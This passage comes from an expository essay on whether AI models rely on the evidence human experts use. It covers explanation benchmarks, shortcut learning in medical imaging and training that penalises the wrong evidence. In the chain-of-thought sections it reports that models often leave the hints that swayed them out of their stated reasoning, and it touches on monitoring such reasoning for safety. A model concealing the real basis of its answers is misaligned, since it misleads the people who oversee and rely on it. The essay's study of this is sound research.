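Qi and colleagues describe the fitted weights as a decision mechanism, which seems too strong for this survey because people don't weigh their race when deciding how long to sleep. Race and marital status probably stand in for circumstances that the fitted model leaves out, such as shift work, commuting and children. A language model could match the weights by reproducing published averages without representing any of those circumstances. Qi and colleagues do caution that the weights depend on the assumed form of the model, and that omitted variables can bias them.

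They also tested the weights' stability by slightly changing the mix of people in the data and refitting the model. The weights changed much less than those from an ordinary regression. This makes them better summaries of behaviour, but they can still be consistent with several underlying processes.

In two hypothetical hospitals, lesions have either ragged or smooth borders and are either large or small. In the first, every dermatologist considers both border and size, calling large ragged lesions malignant and small smooth ones benign. They are undecided about the rest and call half of those malignant. In the second, half of the dermatologists go only by border and the other half only by size. As a group, they also call all the large ragged lesions malignant, none of the small smooth ones and half of the rest. A model fitted to the pooled judgements from either hospital would give border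 and size equal weight, although nobody in the second weighs one against the other. Fitting a separate model to each dermatologist would reveal the difference, but this takes many judgements per person, and the time-use survey has one day from each respondent.

Different processes can also look the same because of the cases chosen. The dermatologist in the earlier example gave border irregularity a weight of 0.8 and size 0.2, and the classifier did the reverse. If every lesion in an archive scores the same on irregularity as on size, the dermatologist and the classifier give each photograph the same score, and no fitting method can tell them apart. Researchers would need to show both of them photographs in which border and size vary independently, perhaps made by editing real ones. Matching responses would then be good evidence that the classifier depends on each feature as much as the dermatologist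 does. The test would reveal a reliance on ink only if researchers also varied the ink.

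## Comparing reasons stated in words

A language model can state its reasons in sentences, such as "the border is irregular", so nobody has to interpret a bright patch on a heat map. But the model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human writing, including textbooks and case reports in which doctors explain their diagnoses. It is therefore likely to follow "this lesion is malignant because" with a mention of an irregular border, whatever its verdict depended on.

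We learn less when a language model's explanation agrees with a dermatologist's than when a saliency map does. Both can be wrong, but the language model has learned to sound like a dermatologist. One set of tests checks whether an explanation uses the criteria that experts use, and another checks whether the stated reasons influenced the answer.

### Scoring an explanation against experts' criteria

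*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measured how well groups of input features, such as regions of an image, matched expert knowledge. Popular explanation methods did poorly. T-FIX extends this work to written explanations. For the March 2026 version, Havaldar and colleagues worked with five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists. An AI research tool drafted criteria for each task from the academic literature, and the experts removed, added and revised criteria until they agreed.

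The list for sepsis has nine criteria. One is an age of at least 65. Another is at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a temperature above 38 °C and a heart rate above 90. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, then scores each explanation in five steps:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each express one fact.
2. It removes claims that the patient's data don't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. About 77 per cent of claims remain.
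3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It labels each group as a complete match with its criterion (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
5. Each claim gets the highest score of any group it belongs to. Removed and ungrouped claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and writes: "The patient is 72, with a temperature of 38.6 °C and a heart rate of 104. Her lactate is raised at 1.8 mmol/L and her platelet count is high. She probably has a urinary infection." Under the rules, its claims would probably get the following scores, though GPT-5-mini might judge some differently.

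| Claim | Closest criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She is 72 | Age of at least 65 | 1 |
| Her temperature is 38.6 °C | At least two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 104 | At least two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| Her lactate is raised at 1.8 | Lactate of at least 2 | 0.5 |
| Her platelet count is high | Signs of organ failure, including a *low* platelet count | 0 |
| She probably has a urinary infection | None (removed as speculation) | 0 |

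The scores total 3.5 over six claims, an average of 0.58. If the model had left out the heart rate, the temperature would be the only sign of inflammation and would probably score 0.5. The average would then be 2/5, or 0.40. An early version of T-FIX scored every claim separately. Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping step after experts objected that some criteria depend on several facts together.

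The score resembles saliency coverage because it measures how much of what the model wrote is relevant, not how much of the relevant evidence it mentioned. An explanation that said only "the patient is 72" would score 1. The score also does not depend on whether the prediction is right. "The patient is not at risk because she is 37" counts as a complete match with the age criterion, even if she has sepsis.

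One of the nine criteria is that staff ordered blood cultures or gave antibiotics within the first two hours. This is sensible evidence for a doctor who joins the case later, but it reflects another doctor's suspicion, just as a surgeon's ink mark beside a lesion does. The benchmark's definition of sepsis also requires either a blood culture or at least two hours of antibiotics as evidence of infection. A model could therefore rely on these orders, predict fairly well on the benchmark and give an expert-aligned explanation, yet be little help with a patient whose infection nobody has suspected.

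### High scores with wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models on seven tasks in January 2026, with 100 examples per task. The models were GPT-5.2-Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six when the prompt asked only for an answer and a short explanation. Three tasks have no percentage because the benchmark scores them by the size of the error.

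| Task | T-FIX score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 0.74–0.90 | – |
| Classify an astronomical object from its changing brightness | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% |
| Rate the politeness of a message | 0.83–0.89 | – |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% |
| Mark where it is safe to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | – |
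| Predict cardiac arrest from a heart recording | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% |
| Predict sepsis from early hospital records | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% |

The scores for emotion and politeness are probably high because many of those criteria are words that appear in the text, such as "thanks" or "sorry". The sepsis criteria often combine several measurements with exact thresholds. Asking the models to reason step by step made no consistent difference. Asking them to question their own reasoning usually lowered the score, for example from 0.91 to 0.73 for GPT-5.2-Pro on emotion, perhaps because the questions and doubts added claims that matched no criterion.

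Models often gave good explanations alongside wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 for its explanations of astronomical objects but classified only 19 per cent of the objects correctly. On sepsis, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest T-FIX score and the lowest accuracy, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score and the highest accuracy. These differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, however. Havaldar and colleagues correlated expert alignment with accuracy for each task and prompting method, and found that most correlations were weak or not statistically significant.

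T-FIX concludes that today's high-performing models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning. This goes further than the results allow, because T-FIX scores only the text of a model's explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The models also had little success to explain on the sepsis task. The best was right 65 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time because half of the test patients were positive.

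### Checking the scorer

T-FIX uses one language model to evaluate explanations from others, so Havaldar and colleagues checked its output on 35 explanations. Two people reviewed each one. They rated its splitting of explanations into claims as 94 per cent accurate, its filtering and grouping as 87 per cent and its final scoring as 92 per cent.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. The reviewers were doctoral students in machine learning who had co-written the paper, although domain experts had trained them. They also agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.40 for both filtering and scoring, and 0.35 for sepsis. Kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, so these values may understate how often the reviewers agreed. Even so, the study offers only weak evidence about difficult cases.

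Domain experts also examined 10 to 20 claims each and accepted most of the labels. The sepsis expert objected when the scorer separately judged findings that doctors would consider together, and pointed out that a risk factor is not a diagnostic criterion. Old age, for example, makes sepsis more likely but isn't a sign that a patient has it. The politeness expert found that GPT-5-mini gave full marks to a claim that the word "we" expressed solidarity, even though "we" referred to an institution.

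In Havaldar and colleagues' comparison, some scores varied considerably with the choice of scorer, although they describe the method as robust to that choice. With GPT-5-mini as the scorer, GPT-5.2-Pro's explanations of gallbladder surgery scored 0.54 and ranked last among the six models. With two other scorers, the same explanations scored 0.68 and 0.69 and ranked second and first. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations of the maps of matter scored 0.74 with one scorer and 0.45 with another. A hospital could use T-FIX to find explanations that contain irrelevant material, but it shouldn't set a pass mark without checking how much the scores depend on the scorer.

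### Planting a reason and looking for it in the text

To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced its answer. The easiest way is to introduce an influence themselves. Most of these experiments study the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones, this text can at least affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

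Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

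Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They included DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model chose C without a hint but B after a hint that favoured B, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. The sixth hint, which only rearranged the options, rarely worked.

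Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7 per cent did, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was almost unrelated to the number of parameters a model used. Young also tried a second method that searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models.

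| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

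The hint giving a professor's opinion has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by one method and the highest by the other. A chain of thought might mention the professor, include a claim that the problem was solved independently, and then end with the professor's answer. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the difference. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one experiment than as a general measure of honesty.

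Some of the cases counted as influenced by the hint may also be coincidences. A small change to a prompt can change a model's answer to a hard question, and the new answer will sometimes match the hinted option by chance. It would then be correct for the chain of thought not to attribute the answer to the hint.

A reader who sees only the final answer gets less information. Using keywords again, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer naturally leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a dermatologist who received only the final answer could miss a mention of ink that an engineer with the full record could find.

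A model may be particularly unlikely to mention shortcuts in its written reasons because they usually help, as ink does in a hospital archive where it usually accompanies melanoma. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

A hospital could adapt the design to its own photographs if it used a language model that accepts images. It would show the model each lesion with and without ink, keep the cases where adding ink changed the verdict to "malignant", and count how many explanations mentioned the ink. A high count would be evidence that explanations can reveal this shortcut, but not that they would reveal others.

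A chain of thought can be useful even when its rate of acknowledgement is low. Young notes that Baker and colleagues consider even an incomplete chain of thought informative for monitoring, because it can still correlate with behaviour that matters for safety. But newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

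### Removing steps from the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on Claude models' answers varied considerably between tasks. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a similar method to 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call *necessity*. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still reached the same answer, which they call *sufficiency*. Their overall score is

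necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.7 per cent, so its score was 0.875 × (1 − 0.017) = 0.86. GPT-5.4's figures were 8.8 per cent and 80.3 per cent, for a score of about 0.02. On 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it doesn't improve accuracy and its individual steps make little difference to the answer. If removing a step doesn't change the answer, that alone is weak evidence that the reasoning is decorative. A good doctor with five findings that all suggest the same diagnosis wouldn't change her mind if one were removed. Similarly, when a lesion has both ink and a ragged border, removing one may not change a model's diagnosis even if the model uses both. The model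 can also recover a fact removed from its reasoning by rereading the original question.

One of their own experiments supports this interpretation. They wrote film reviews with either a single clue to the reviewer's opinion or conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, the necessity of each step rose from 3 per cent with a single clue to 35 per cent with conflicting clues. A similar test for skin lesions would remove each finding from the chain of thought in turn, using cases where the border suggests melanoma but the colour doesn't.

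Other results in the study also call for caution. Without a chain of thought, the model Kimi-K2.5 correctly labelled reviews as positive or negative only 3 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a problem with the output seems more likely than an inability to judge reviews. Basu and Chakraborty tried other prompt formats and got 0 per cent, which doesn't remove the doubt. They also argue that individual steps matter because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but this argument is partly circular. They didn't know whether the reasoning mode of Grok-4, one of their main counterexamples, had received such training, so they classified it by its behaviour.

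### Moral reasons

A model can also give an acceptable moral answer for the wrong reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between *moral performance* (producing acceptable answers) and *moral competence* (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). Haas and colleagues call the risk of confusing the two the *facsimile problem*, since a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's co-authors works, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision where the distinction would matter.

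Tests of moral competence are hard to design. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that moral judgements depend on many interacting considerations, and that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will answer the next question from the same perspective as the last.

Several evaluations, including *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), assess how a model reasons about moral questions, not just the verdict it reaches. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, combine them into a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information. They criticise earlier tests for using ready-made scenarios that point out the relevant features.

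*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that some of this research underestimates the models, because open-ended questions don't elicit everything the models can provide. When frontier models wrote marking schemes for moral cases, their schemes included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a case, but much weaker evidence that those considerations determine their decisions, just as a textbook description of melanoma doesn't show what a classifier relied on.

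*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model picks out the same moral features when morally irrelevant details change, which avoids having to mark each response as right or wrong. In a transplant case, for example, an evaluator might change the patients' names. If the stated reasons changed too, they would be unreliable. But a model could also give stable reasons by reciting them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that they overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages on a psychological scale of moral development, with almost identical patterns across different dilemmas. In some models, the justification didn't match the chosen action.

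The same paper proposes dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding moral language supports one action and sound logic supports another. In these cases, a model that acts on its stated reasons should choose the action it justifies, while one that has only learned the language should often justify one action and choose another.

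## Whether agreement makes a model more reliable

A dermatologist who recognises melanoma partly by its ragged border can use the same sign in another hospital, because melanomas tend to have ragged borders there too. Ink marks on the skin are less dependable, since hospitals differ in when they mark a lesion. We might therefore expect a classifier that relies on the dermatologist's evidence to keep more of its accuracy when conditions change than one that relies on cues such as ink.

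Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action* (2026), state the assumption behind this hypothesis. They divide each picture into an object and a background, and assume that the object has the same relationship to the right answer in the old setting and the new one. If only the background changes, a model that ignores the background gives the same output as before. That output can still be wrong. A classifier that called every lesion benign would also be unaffected by ink, so the model must also use enough of the relevant evidence.

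The assumption can also fail. A ragged border may be hard to see in a blurred phone photograph, so even good human evidence can lose its value in a new clinic. And a model may find a sign people have missed that is as dependable as the ones they know.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

Some of the clearest failures involve chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then carried out *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from places or times not included in its training data. The test data included X-rays from Indiana, which none of the pneumonia networks had trained on. The table gives the AUROC, or how often a network ranks an X-ray with pneumonia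 above one without it.

| Training X-rays | Tested on both hospitals pooled | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | – | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | – | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network's score fell from 0.931 on pooled X-rays from its two training hospitals to 0.815 elsewhere. This doesn't show that it read X-rays worse elsewhere, because it scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when the training hospitals were tested separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2 per cent of NIH's did, so identifying the hospital an X-ray came from helped predict pneumonia.

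A rough calculation shows how much knowing the hospital helped. About 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from NIH. If a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, it will rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 73 per cent of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25 per cent of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Counting half of the ties as correct gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861 without using anything in the X-rays.

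A network could easily learn this rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. To check whether pneumonia networks exploited the difference between the hospitals, they drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on X-rays from these hospitals and from Indiana. When the rate was 9 per cent at one hospital and 1 per cent at the other, it scored higher on X-rays from the two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The hospitals and the number of cases stayed the same, so the network had most likely learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

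The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest score of the three in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so this could be chance. But a network can learn a shortcut and also learn more about the disease from a larger, more varied archive. A hospital choosing between classifiers should compare their external scores directly, because the classifier with the largest drop may still be the best available.

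### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a common practice from early in the pandemic, when developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources was therefore also a difference between patients with and without COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

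Networks trained on Valencia's X-rays also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset, even though Valencia's positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so it is less likely to be explained by the two datasets defining the disease differently.

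Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only a handful of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. The result is for one pair of images, but it confirms that the network used the letters the maps had highlighted.

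Some shortcuts may work in both the old hospital and the new one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. Suppose men have COVID-19 more often than women in several cities. A network that recognises men will score above chance in those cities without detecting any sign of the disease, and will fail where that difference disappears. External validation measures performance only in the places tested, so it can miss this kind of reliance. Comparing the model's evidence with a person's might catch it earlier, although a heat map would be a poor way to spot a property like sex, which affects much of the image.

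According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically. Several hospitals had deployed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, other models can learn the shortcut too. COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, contained shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. One of the three was BIMCV, which also supplied DeGrave's positive X-rays from Valencia. This result is compatible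 with DeGrave's finding, because DeGrave's negatives came from a different collection and the networks detect only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

### Comparing many ordinary models

The X-ray studies show that a shortcut can ruin a model, but researchers chose those datasets because they suspected a problem. In the digit and smile experiments, the networks with low overlap did fail on changed data, but the researchers had built in the bias. These results don't show whether, among ordinary models, the ones that agree more with people are more reliable.

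Bang and colleagues looked for a link between explanation alignment and accuracy in 195 networks from a public library. The networks have 1 million to 200 million parameters and sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection. Each network's alignment score measured how well its explanations matched the human evidence, which was the box around the labelled object. Some highly accurate networks had low scores, and some with high scores were inaccurate. Results for written explanations were similar, with most correlations between T-FIX scores and accuracy weak or not significant.

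The alignment scores also depended heavily on how Bang and colleagues measured them. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. With plain gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Image transformers process a picture as a grid of patches, and their plain-gradient maps often highlight whole rectangular blocks, so the lower scores may come from the maps rather than from the transformers using worse evidence.

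Bang and colleagues tested generalisation on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer, using one labelled picture per class. The networks with higher alignment on ImageNet did no better. Bang and colleagues suggest that alignment may reveal differences in behaviour without predicting how well a model generalises, or that it may be unnecessary for pictures this simple, which usually contain a single object.

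Another reason not to treat this as a refutation of the hypothesis is that the fitted classifier makes new decisions about new categories. The test therefore measures whether the network's internal features are useful for a different task. It provides little evidence about whether an ink-reliant melanoma classifier would fail in a clinic without ink. A closer test would keep the categories the same and change the backgrounds, cameras or hospitals.

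Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, had already found that agreement could fall as accuracy rose. Their human evidence came from online games in which a player reveals the parts of a picture that a partner needs to recognise it. They compared the resulting maps with plain gradients from 84 networks. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so 100 per cent means that a network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

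The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38 per cent alignment, a raw correlation of only about 0.25. Alignment fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt classified 85.8 per cent of pictures correctly but was only 22 per cent aligned, the same as a network with 63 per cent accuracy. Only half of the networks matched people better than a single average map, which was the same for every picture and reflected people's tendency to click near the centre.

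Fel and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may have become better than people at the task, or may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. A network with better-than-human skill could well keep its advantage on pictures from elsewhere, while one that relies on those shortcuts would lose it. The study measured accuracy only on ImageNet, so it doesn't show which networks would stay more accurate when the pictures change.

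*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the pattern to newer networks, examining hundreds of them, including 111 with human-level accuracy. Agreement with people about which pixels were important rose with accuracy up to a point, then dropped sharply. The networks' predictions of neuron activity in monkeys showed a similar reversal. The network that agreed most with people had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. Robustness and agreement may therefore be connected in some cases, but one network is weak evidence, and the robustness training may have led to the agreement rather than the other way around.

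By contrast, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that, among the vision models it tested, those whose internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain scans also generalised better. This needn't conflict with the results on important pixels, because a model could organise pictures much as a brain does and still base its final answer on the background. "Alignment with humans" covers several measurements, and a result for one shouldn't be assumed to hold for the others.

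Comparisons like these also can't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of other differences between models, such as size and training data. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) attributes the gap between networks and people to data and learning algorithms rather than to architecture. If that is right, researchers should be able to use training to change which evidence a model uses and see whether it becomes more reliable.

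### Penalising reliance on the wrong evidence

In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to do this, which they called "right for the right reasons". Training adjusts a network to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. Their loss has three parts:

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + *λ* Σₙ Σᵢ (*Aₙᵢ* × ∂/∂*xₙᵢ* Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ*)² + *γ* Σⱼ *θⱼ*²

- **Right answers.** For photograph *n*, *yₙₖ* is 1 if *k* is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and *ŷₙₖ* is the probability the network gives to class *k*. This part is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability.
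- **Right reasons.** *Aₙᵢ* is 1 if an expert has ruled out pixel *i* as evidence and 0 if the network may use it. The derivative measures how much the network's log probabilities change when that pixel changes slightly. The network pays a penalty for sensitivity to excluded pixels, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.
- **Regularisation.** The *θⱼ* are the network's internal numbers. Keeping them small, to a degree set by *γ*, discourages it from memorising its training photographs.

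For example, suppose a simple classifier adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability of malignancy *p*. An expert has excluded ink, which has a weight of 2. For two classes, the derivative is (1 − 2*p*) times the weight. If the lesion is malignant and *p* is 0.9, the derivative is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56*λ*. Now suppose training lowers the weight on ink to 0.5 and raises the weight on the ragged border until *p* is 0.9 again. The penalty falls to 0.16*λ*, while the right-answers part of the loss stays at about 0.11. The classifier gives the same answer in both cases, but the total loss is lower for the version that relies on the border.

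Making *A* takes the most work, because someone has to mark the excluded pixels in every photograph. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues reduced this work in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026) by using a model that accepts both pictures and text. An expert writes a short description of each class. The method then makes saliency maps for the photographs on which the classifier is most confident, since those are the most likely to contain an easy shortcut. It divides each map into regions, and GPT-4o compares them with the expert's description and rules out the irrelevant ones. The method then trains the classifier further with the Ross loss.

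One of their tests closely resembles the ink example. In a set of skin lesion photographs, half of the benign lesions had coloured bandages beside them, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. A classifier trained on these photographs could learn that a bandage means "benign", which would be dangerous for a patient with a bandage and a melanoma. In the test photographs, bandages were equally common in both classes. The other test used knee X-rays with hospital tags on 50 per cent of the healthy knees and 2.5 per cent of the arthritic ones.

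Koebler and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as arthritic knees with tags. This accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points on the knees over seven training runs, with no loss of overall accuracy. It also rose significantly on the skin lesions. Another method, which balances the groups by discarding training pictures, raised accuracy even more for the worst group of knees but substantially lowered overall accuracy. The gain on the knees was 20 points with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o.

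This directly supports the hypothesis, because the researchers changed the evidence and then tested under different conditions. For the skin lesions, GPT-4o ruled out nearly everything outside the lesion, so nobody had to anticipate bandages. But both datasets contained a strong shortcut, and the test sets were designed to expose it. The gain would probably be smaller for a classifier with no serious shortcut. The mask could even do harm if the surrounding skin contains useful evidence, such as cancerous cells beyond the edge of the pigment.

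The results are more mixed without a planted shortcut. Hong and colleagues developed ALIGN, in which a second network learns a mask of the parts of a picture that the classifier needs to recognise the object. The classifier then learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask. No person marks the pictures, so ALIGN tests whether concentrating on the object helps, rather than whether agreeing with people does.

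Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four photograph collections and tested them on each of the other three, which gives twelve combinations. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight and less accurate in four. The largest gain was from 90.0 to 96.6 per cent, the largest loss was from 73.4 to 65.8 per cent, and the average gain was about 1.3 percentage points.

The quality of the masks also mattered. When Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with those from a general object-outlining program, accuracy on six of eight datasets was lower than with no masks. They still describe external masks as an improvement over none. A hospital that trained a classifier on hasty outlines of lesions could easily make it less accurate.

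The evidence people use can also guide training without excluding anything. The "neural harmonizer" of Fel and colleagues penalises differences between a network's gradient map and the human map, at several levels of detail. It raised one transformer's alignment from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent and its accuracy by 4 per cent, so agreement and accuracy don't have to conflict. But the accuracy test used ImageNet again, where the dataset's shortcuts still work, so it doesn't show that the network would do better on other data.

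*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) trained networks to organise pictures more as people do, then tested them under changed conditions, using pictures from different subgroups than those in the training data. Accuracy improved on all four benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the networks were aligned with people's judgements of which things are similar, and a dermatologist's outline doesn't contain that information.

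### What a high overlap means after this training

A match between a classifier's map and the dermatologist's outline is evidence about what the classifier learned if engineers trained it with ordinary labels. But if they trained it to match the outline, they would expect a high overlap even from a classifier that still relies on ink.

The Ross loss leaves a gap of this kind because it penalises gradients, which can be zero even when the output depends on the ink. A classifier could reduce its penalty by becoming less sensitive to small changes in the ink while still relying on it. The gradient map would then show nothing where the ink sits beside the lesion, but erasing the ink would still change the classification.

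Training can also move the map to the right region without changing which property of that region the model uses. This is why correcting the maps barely helped in Stammer and colleagues' grey cube experiment, where the misleading colour was inside the approved region.

People's approval of the new maps has the same weakness. Koebler and colleagues showed 18 participants saliency maps from before and after training, and in 86 per cent of cases they judged the later maps closer to their expectations. But the classifier had been trained to produce maps like these. The improvement on the worst-performing group is much better evidence, because it depends on the classifier's answers and not on how its maps look.

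An engineer therefore needs a test that the training did not target. She could replace the ink with healthy skin, use a different type of saliency map, or collect photographs from another clinic. Fel and colleagues, for example, showed people and networks pictures with only some of the important pixels visible and asked whether each contained an animal. The harmonised transformer responded more like people than the ordinary one did, although its training had only concerned where the important pixels were. Higher overlap is not a good reason for a hospital to prefer a harmonised classifier to an ordinary one, because the training targeted overlap.

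### When the model knows something people don't

Penalising a model for using anything that experts ignore would also discourage it from using good evidence they have missed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a network that predicted people's sex from photographs of the retina, with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference between the sexes that would let them do the same. An overlap score would have been useless, because the specialists had no evidence to mark.

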